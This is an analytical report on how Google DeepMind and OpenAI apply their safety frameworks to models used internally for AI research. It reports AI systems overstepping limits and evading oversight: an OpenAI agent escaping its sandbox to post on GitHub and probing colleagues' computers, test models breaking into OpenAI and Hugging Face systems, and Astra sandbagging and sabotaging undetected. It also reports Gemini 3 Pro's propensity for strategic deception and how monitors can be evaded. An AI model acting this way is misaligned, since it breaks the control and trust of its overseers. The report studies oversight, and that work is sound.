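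If Google can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model as having reached it and applies the corresponding safeguards. Google initially couldn't rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CCL for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Google has not reported doing this for research ability.

### Tests for sabotage inside Google

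RE-Bench measures a model's ability to do research but doesn't test whether it would damage the research it helps with. Outside testers examined sabotage separately for Gemini 3 Pro, including whether a model might sabotage work on its successors. They found Gemini 3 Pro better at sabotage than earlier Gemini models, but inconsistent on complex, multi-step attempts. They concluded that it was unlikely to be able to cause catastrophic harm on its own by sabotaging AI research during internal deployment, and Google's experts agreed.

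The testers also looked at the model's inclinations, including in scenarios that imitated AI research inside a company with nobody monitoring the model. They found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter deceptive behaviour in real work, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its situation.

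That makes Google's reassurance depend almost entirely on the model's limited abilities. If a later model had the same inclination and more ability, Google would need to show that its monitoring worked. It has some evidence that its monitors could at least read Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. By its measures, 99.98% of the transcripts were comprehensible and 99.85% were informative about the model's output. With minor exceptions, Google also avoided rewarding the model for the content of its reasoning, because doing so could have taught it to write harmless-looking thoughts. A monitor can make little use of reasoning it can't read, though readable reasoning may still be misleading.

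### Gemini 4 Argon and the pace of research

In its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google went beyond individual tasks to consider AI research as a whole. It found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that "some components of AI R&D are getting automated, but humans remain involved".

The first finding puts Argon below the acceleration CCL. The second is consistent with Argon being below the automation CCL, but it doesn't establish this if replacing a single team is enough to reach that level. One team's work could be fully automated while people remained involved in most of Google's research.

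A model can automate parts of research without speeding up the whole very much. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that writing code takes 40% of a research project's time, and that planning, waiting for experiments and interpreting results take the other 60%. If agents let researchers write code 35% faster, the project takes 0.6 + (0.4 ÷ 1.35), or about 0.90, of its previous time, and research goes about 12% faster. Even if coding took no time, research would go only 1.67 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6), which is less than the doubling that Google gave as an example of substantial acceleration in version 2.0 of its framework.

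Google's own figures for Argon are good evidence that it automates some of the work, but they don't conflict with the finding about end-to-end progress. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports that software engineers using Argon in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, increased their agentic code submissions by more than 35% and cut rollbacks, which undo faulty changes, by nearly a third. It also reports that the Chrome team finished months of restructuring work in weeks. These figures come from a product launch and concern software engineers rather than AI researchers. Some of the extra submissions may also have replaced code that people would otherwise have written themselves.

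Statements by Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, are harder to reconcile with it. On 29 November, the News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that he had described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Four days earlier, Schock had summarised him as saying that the lab was still some way from recursive self-improvement.

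The two accounts probably use the term differently. The News International applies it to AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, which could still leave people in charge. Schock's account makes more sense if the term means a process that runs largely without people. Both accounts are second-hand, so neither is strong evidence against Google's formal finding. But if AI help has become a major reason for Google's progress, the company is getting closer to the situation its acceleration CCL describes.

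Google's launch of four Gemini 4 models in the autumn of 2026 is weak evidence of a faster pace, because Google chooses when to release its models. A better test would be how long Google takes to make a fixed gain, such as halving the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard.

### Argon's loss-of-control assessment

In the Argon report, Google also assessed the model against the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level (TCL). A model that reaches this level needs periodic assessments of the remaining risk. The report includes a general assessment of loss-of-control risk, about ten pages long, but this does not prove that Argon reached the TCL, because Google could also write one for a model below it.

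Google lists the assessment's key assumptions in a separate section. This makes the assessment more like a safety case, because reviewers can check each assumption and reopen the decision if one stops being true. For internal use, the most important assumptions would be about what the model is allowed to do. For instance, an assessment that assumed a person approves every training run would no longer apply once agents could start runs themselves.

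The report also covers AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. Its alignment assessment looks for cheating, overreach and specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose). Both matter more for internal research agents than another benchmark score would. An agent that cheats to make its experiment look successful could mislead the people designing the next model, even if it had no long-term plan to deceive.

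### No model cards for Carbon and Neon

Google updated Argon's model card on 13 October, the day it made the model generally available. It published a safety post the same day, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). As of 23 November, however, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* listed no card for Gemini 4 Carbon or Gemini 4 Neon, although the testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked Carbon in late October and Neon on 18 November.

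Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the firm's index, the sort of gain that should lead Google to consider a new assessment. But only selected users had access to Carbon at the time, and Google's framework lets reviewers waive the full assessment for a small external release. For Neon, Google might have relied on an earlier model's results, as it did for Gemini 3 Flash. The missing cards leave the public without a conclusion about either model's research abilities, but they do not show that Google skipped its tests.

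### A safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The closest public example of a Google safety case for internal use is a 2025 argument by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by scheming. The argument covered internal deployment but was not made under the ML research rule. Google had judged the model to be below every CCL, so its framework did not require a safety case.

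The safety case has a simple structure:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances that it can put to use.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore, it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The first step draws on published research and on Google's analysis of three threats: sabotage of code, research and an organisation's decisions. The second step relies on 16 tests, five of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The conclusion follows if both steps are true. A model needs to fall short on only one of the two abilities, either stealth or situational awareness.

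A big advantage of this approach is that Google doesn't have to prove a model is aligned if the model couldn't succeed anyway. But the argument stops working as models improve. In November 2025, Google found that Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven situational awareness challenges, broadly similar to the Gemini 2.5 models. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. It remained below the alert threshold because its performance on the others was inconsistent, and its stealth results had barely changed.

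If situational awareness continues to improve, the argument will eventually depend on stealth alone. Google would then have to be right both that the model's stealth is below the limit and that it set that limit correctly.

### What outside reviewers found

Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining the safety case. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, praised Google DeepMind for publishing the safety case and setting out its argument clearly, but they found that it did not establish its claim about stealth.

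Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill to commit sabotage. The reviewers considered this an intuitive analogy rather than evidence. Sabotage may also be rare because few employees have wanted to commit it, in which case its rarity does not show that oversight would stop one who did.

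Barrett and colleagues offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused billions of dollars in damage. In August 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change by somebody with access to an important system got past the usual checks without exceptional stealth.

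The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers adopted their own definition, which included losses of more than $1 billion. Knight Capital lost less than half that. Both cases were accidents, whereas a scheming model would have to introduce a harmful flaw on purpose and make it look like an honest mistake. That takes some skill, but probably much less than the top human level that Google DeepMind assumed, especially if the model already has permission to change the system.

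The reviewers also found routes to severe harm that the safety case did not cover. A model might weaken Google's safety systems without causing immediate damage, and its successor could then exploit the weakness. Even without scheming, the systems could be weakened if staff relied too heavily on an unreliable model. An argument that only rules out severe harm by the current model might cover neither problem, although both are among the main reasons to worry about research agents.

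Google DeepMind also did not specify whether the safety case covered the model alone or included the tools and software around it. It also did not say which teams would use the model, for what, or under what oversight. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a few researchers or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and makes products such as Search, Android and Chrome. The safety case had one conclusion for all internal uses, although a flaw in software that billions of people use is much more dangerous than a flaw in an experiment that three people will check.

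Barrett and colleagues wanted the safety case to include a statement of what behaviour would make it invalid, because the case relied on the model lacking certain abilities and Google DeepMind was deliberately improving some of them. Situational awareness, for example, makes a model more useful for ordinary work. With a clear expiry condition, Google's staff would have known when good results on the original 16 tests were no longer enough.

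The reviewers could not determine whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case when deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5, or whether it was only exploratory research. They had consulted the company's framework and the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, and Google DeepMind had clarified the main claim and had a chance to comment on a draft of the review. If the safety case was only research, its flaws had no direct effect on the decision, but Google DeepMind also would not have had to keep the model from staff if the argument had failed.

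## How OpenAI has applied its rules to its own models

OpenAI has had to apply its rule for Critical models only once, in the summer of 2026. Its model Astra had become so good at hacking into computer systems that OpenAI paused some of the work on it and tightened security around the rest. Astra's ability to do AI research looked less worrying. On a test of fixing bugs in real experiments, the model fell below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability, the lower of its two thresholds.

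### Tests of research ability

In February 2026, OpenAI judged its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to be below High in self-improvement. It has since changed its tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on Astra, says the company adopted five new tests when it launched Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Models were nearing the top score on one older test, and another contained problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions. Those problems lowered every model's score, so the test may have made models look further from High than they were. The change makes it hard to compare Astra with any model before Sol.

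| Test | Task | How OpenAI scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs in OpenAI's own experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days | Share of bugs resolved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness, and speed compared with a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Speed up the training of a small language model on one processor | Share of the baseline training time saved |
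| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an openly available model in five hours on one processor | Share of the gap closed between that model and a version already tuned to follow instructions |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 problems from public machine-learning competitions | Rank against a set of strong solutions |

Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, or 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI thinks debugging may be an early sign of faster research, because bugs waste computing power and fixing them takes a lot of searching but no new infrastructure. If so, the High threshold may be close. It must lie somewhere within the remaining nine bugs, so a successor that fixed all of them would cross it.

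Astra also beat Sol on the NanoGPT test. The best human solution scores 72.38%, meaning it cuts a 100-minute training run to about 28 minutes. OpenAI warns that success with such a small model doesn't show that an AI can design and run training at the largest scale.

But OpenAI defines High by a model's impact on its researchers compared with 2024, and none of the five tests measures that. The heavy use of agents that Kahn reported comes close to giving every researcher an engineering assistant, although Astra wasn't necessarily doing the work. A score on 41 bugs therefore can't determine whether Astra reaches High.

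Whether Astra reached High in self-improvement made little practical difference. The main table in OpenAI's framework requires only security controls at that level, and Astra already needed at least those because of its hacking ability.

### A research agent that left its sandbox

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a model that had failed in unexpected ways. One of the failures happened while the model was doing AI research. OpenAI was testing it internally on a public contest in which entrants try to train a small language model in the fewest steps. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, which the company uses for messaging, but the contest's instructions were to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants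 had already seen the method, and six later record-setting submissions cited it.

Before giving staff limited access again, OpenAI replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. That included a case in which the model tried, without success or good reason, to get into other employees' computers, which a stricter reviewer might have rated as more severe.

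OpenAI's account of the episode doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework, although version 2 can cover significant agents that the company deploys only internally. OpenAI seems to have paused and restored access on its own judgement, without any threshold requiring it to.

### Internal runs without monitoring

In early July, models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Most of the activity came from a research model about the size of Sol that the company never planned to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An internal service that the agents were using stopped working on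 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Outside internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools, and this test was among the unmonitored runs.

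OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. Those safeguards were stronger than the ones it had used in its own test of the models' hacking ability.

Version 2 of the framework did little to prevent this. Its misalignment rule for models with High cybersecurity capability applies to "large-scale internal deployment", and a company could reasonably argue that a test is not a deployment.

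### Astra becomes the first Critical model

OpenAI tested Astra's hacking ability over a few days in early August, concluded on the night of the 6th that it could not rule out Critical capability, and announced this the next day. It could do this quickly because a model either gets into a system or doesn't, which makes hacking comparatively easy to test. The lagging indicator for self-improvement would need several months of results.

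OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. It also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure environments, with safety and alignment work due to move first. Monitoring added an overhead of roughly 20%, though this varied a lot between workloads. That is about a sixth of the total (20 units out of every 120), not a fifth of the machine, as Constantin described it.

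On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large run under new safety and security requirements but held back some smaller experimental runs. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released the model two days later.

The evidence for the designation was strong but not uniform. In a supervised trial, Astra developed a working attack on a widely used web browser in 29 hours, without expert help. That version of the browser turned out to lack some protections, so the testers asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took 12 more hours. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One of the two ways a model can qualify as Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a less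 cautious company might have kept Astra at High.

### Whether OpenAI followed its written rule

OpenAI's rule requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Its handling of Astra was stricter than the rule in one respect and looser in another.

| What the framework requires | What OpenAI did with Astra | How well they match |
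|---|---|---|
| Act when a model reaches Critical | Acted on 7 August, when it could not rule Critical out | Stricter than the rule |
| Halt further development | Paused work that did not meet the new controls and held back its largest run, but continued smaller-scale work | Looser than the rule |
| Specify a Critical standard before resuming | Listed stricter controls on 7 August, restarted a large run on 28 August, and described what the safeguards must achieve on 1 September | Partly, because it never added a standard to the framework before resuming |
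| Sufficiently minimise the risk during development | Added isolation, monitoring and alignment tests | Matches, in OpenAI's own judgement |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down development" until it had the right safeguards, and that its framework required this. "Slow down" fairly describes what OpenAI did, but the framework requires a halt.

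The two-week pause is weaker evidence of compliance than it looks. In August OpenAI presented it as part of a response to both the Hugging Face incident and the finding about Astra. On 1 September, however, it said the pause followed the incident and was meant to harden its training infrastructure. OpenAI might therefore have paused that training even if Astra had been poor at hacking.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when tests cannot rule it out. If OpenAI had fully followed that practice with Astra, the halt would have begun on 7 August. OpenAI could argue from the wording that the halt never had to begin, because it did not formally declare Astra Critical until 1 September, and by then it had stronger safeguards in place.

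OpenAI kept non-compliant work paused until each workload met its new controls, so it didn't act as though the rule only required it to specify a standard. The company could also argue for that reading, however, because it listed the controls the same day.

OpenAI's own explanation is more practical. On 7 August it wrote that it wanted further development to happen "safely and securely", so it never presented its measures as a complete stop. It later explained that smaller training runs would let it study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. That is a good reason to keep using the model, since nobody can show that a monitor works on Astra without running Astra. OpenAI had dropped the beta's exemption for safety work, but it acted much as though the exemption still applied. However, it didn't say that all its smaller-scale work was for safety.

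### The evidence for continuing

OpenAI relied heavily on signs that Astra was better behaved than Sol. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, it gave each model very hard hacking tasks and checked whether the model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests simulating the original conditions, while Astra never did. OpenAI also ran both models through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

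A score of zero is weak evidence of good behaviour unless the number of tests is large. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 tests without misbehaving (0.97¹⁰⁰). Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the warnings in its system card, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Astra may also have recognised that it was being tested in some cases.

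The more serious problem is that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected too. Half as many flags could therefore mean that Astra behaves better, or that it gives the monitors less evidence to detect. OpenAI points out that the evasion happened mainly when testers asked for it. It also found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

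Containment has a similar weakness. OpenAI built a test from 22 programs inspired by those in its internal systems. Astra broke into 10 of them, and Sol broke into one. The company stresses that its security doesn't depend on these programs, because further layers of protection surround them.

In a safety case for internal use, OpenAI would have to explain how these imperfect safeguards support one another. For example, it might argue that Astra rarely attempts sabotage and that the outer layers of containment limit the damage when a monitor misses an attempt. OpenAI wrote an internal Safeguards Report on Astra and published a summary, but it says the report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision on the public launch. In its section on internal deployment, OpenAI mentions neither a Safeguards Report nor the group's approval.

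That section does confirm that the framework "requires safeguards even for internal deployment" of Astra, which OpenAI attributes to the model's cybersecurity capability and its ability to act autonomously. This is consistent with OpenAI's argument in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex that the rule applies only to models with both. For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use and a period of restricted access before wider use as a coding agent. Some internal work with Astra had begun before the full set of safeguards was ready, so there was already work for OpenAI to pause.

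### What must happen before staff use a model

In November 2026 OpenAI described its general approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which puts containment first during research, and alignment tests and close monitoring first during internal deployment. To move from one stage to the next, a model has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞. Before internal deployment, OpenAI requires or sets up:

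- tests of the model's alignment and of how easy it is to monitor, some of which look for specific failures such as getting round security restrictions, while others replay records of past Codex work
- automated filters against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, in the same configuration as for the public
- monitoring of everything the model does, with particular attention to attempts to send data outside the company

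Employees who use Codex normally also have to use an automatic check that returns risky actions to them for a decision.

OpenAI describes the move to internal deployment as a large change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, Slack, and the company's source code and infrastructure. Containment then provides less protection, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment. But OpenAI also says that at the research stage, alignment alone cannot yet be trusted to prevent harm. Because getting more access does not make a model more trustworthy, the tests between the two stages have to justify the extra trust.

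The new practices are looser than the framework about who reviews the decision. Under Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews every covered deployment. In November, OpenAI said that the group may check decisions at each stage, with the board's Safety and Security Committee overseeing them. The two are consistent if some internal deployments fall outside the framework, but that leaves open who reviews those models.

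The boundary between research and internal deployment is particularly important when models are used for AI research. The research stage includes training and testing a model, as well as using it in an isolated environment. OpenAI's example of such use is the 10,000 agents it combined to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If the 30 engineers from the earlier example kept their agent in such an environment, the agent could design experiments for OpenAI's next model before passing the tests for internal deployment. Isolation might stop the agent from attacking another company, but not from planting a flaw in the training code it was asked to write.

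On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training got limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system for the research stage detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. Unless the alert belonged to a less serious category, they far exceeded the 30-minute limit that OpenAI had set in August.

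OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. By November it could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. In a similar case, most of the delay would now come from people deciding whether to give that instruction.

OpenAI's November practices also make it more likely that outsiders will hear about such failures. Under them, OpenAI investigates breaches of its safeguards even when they cause no harm, and discloses them when it considers this possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

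None of this appears to require a written safety argument before staff start using a model. 日本時事新聞 describes a requirement for tests and a review. OpenAI has been more ambitious about training, for which it proposed structured safety documents in September. While a model is still isolated, a team following both sets of practices might have to argue in writing that the training run is safe. The team might then give the finished model access to the company's source code based on test results.

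### The promised revision

OpenAI does not appear to have published its revised Preparedness Framework by late November. In August it promised that the new version would better account for the environments in which models operate, which could close the gap that left the Hugging Face test unmonitored.

Version 2 remains OpenAI's published rule until the revision appears, and it still lacks a Critical standard. If a model reached Critical in self-improvement now, OpenAI would be under the same instruction to halt that it only partly followed with Astra. It would also have much less relevant experience, because safeguards built to stop a model from breaking into other systems don't show whether its research can be trusted.
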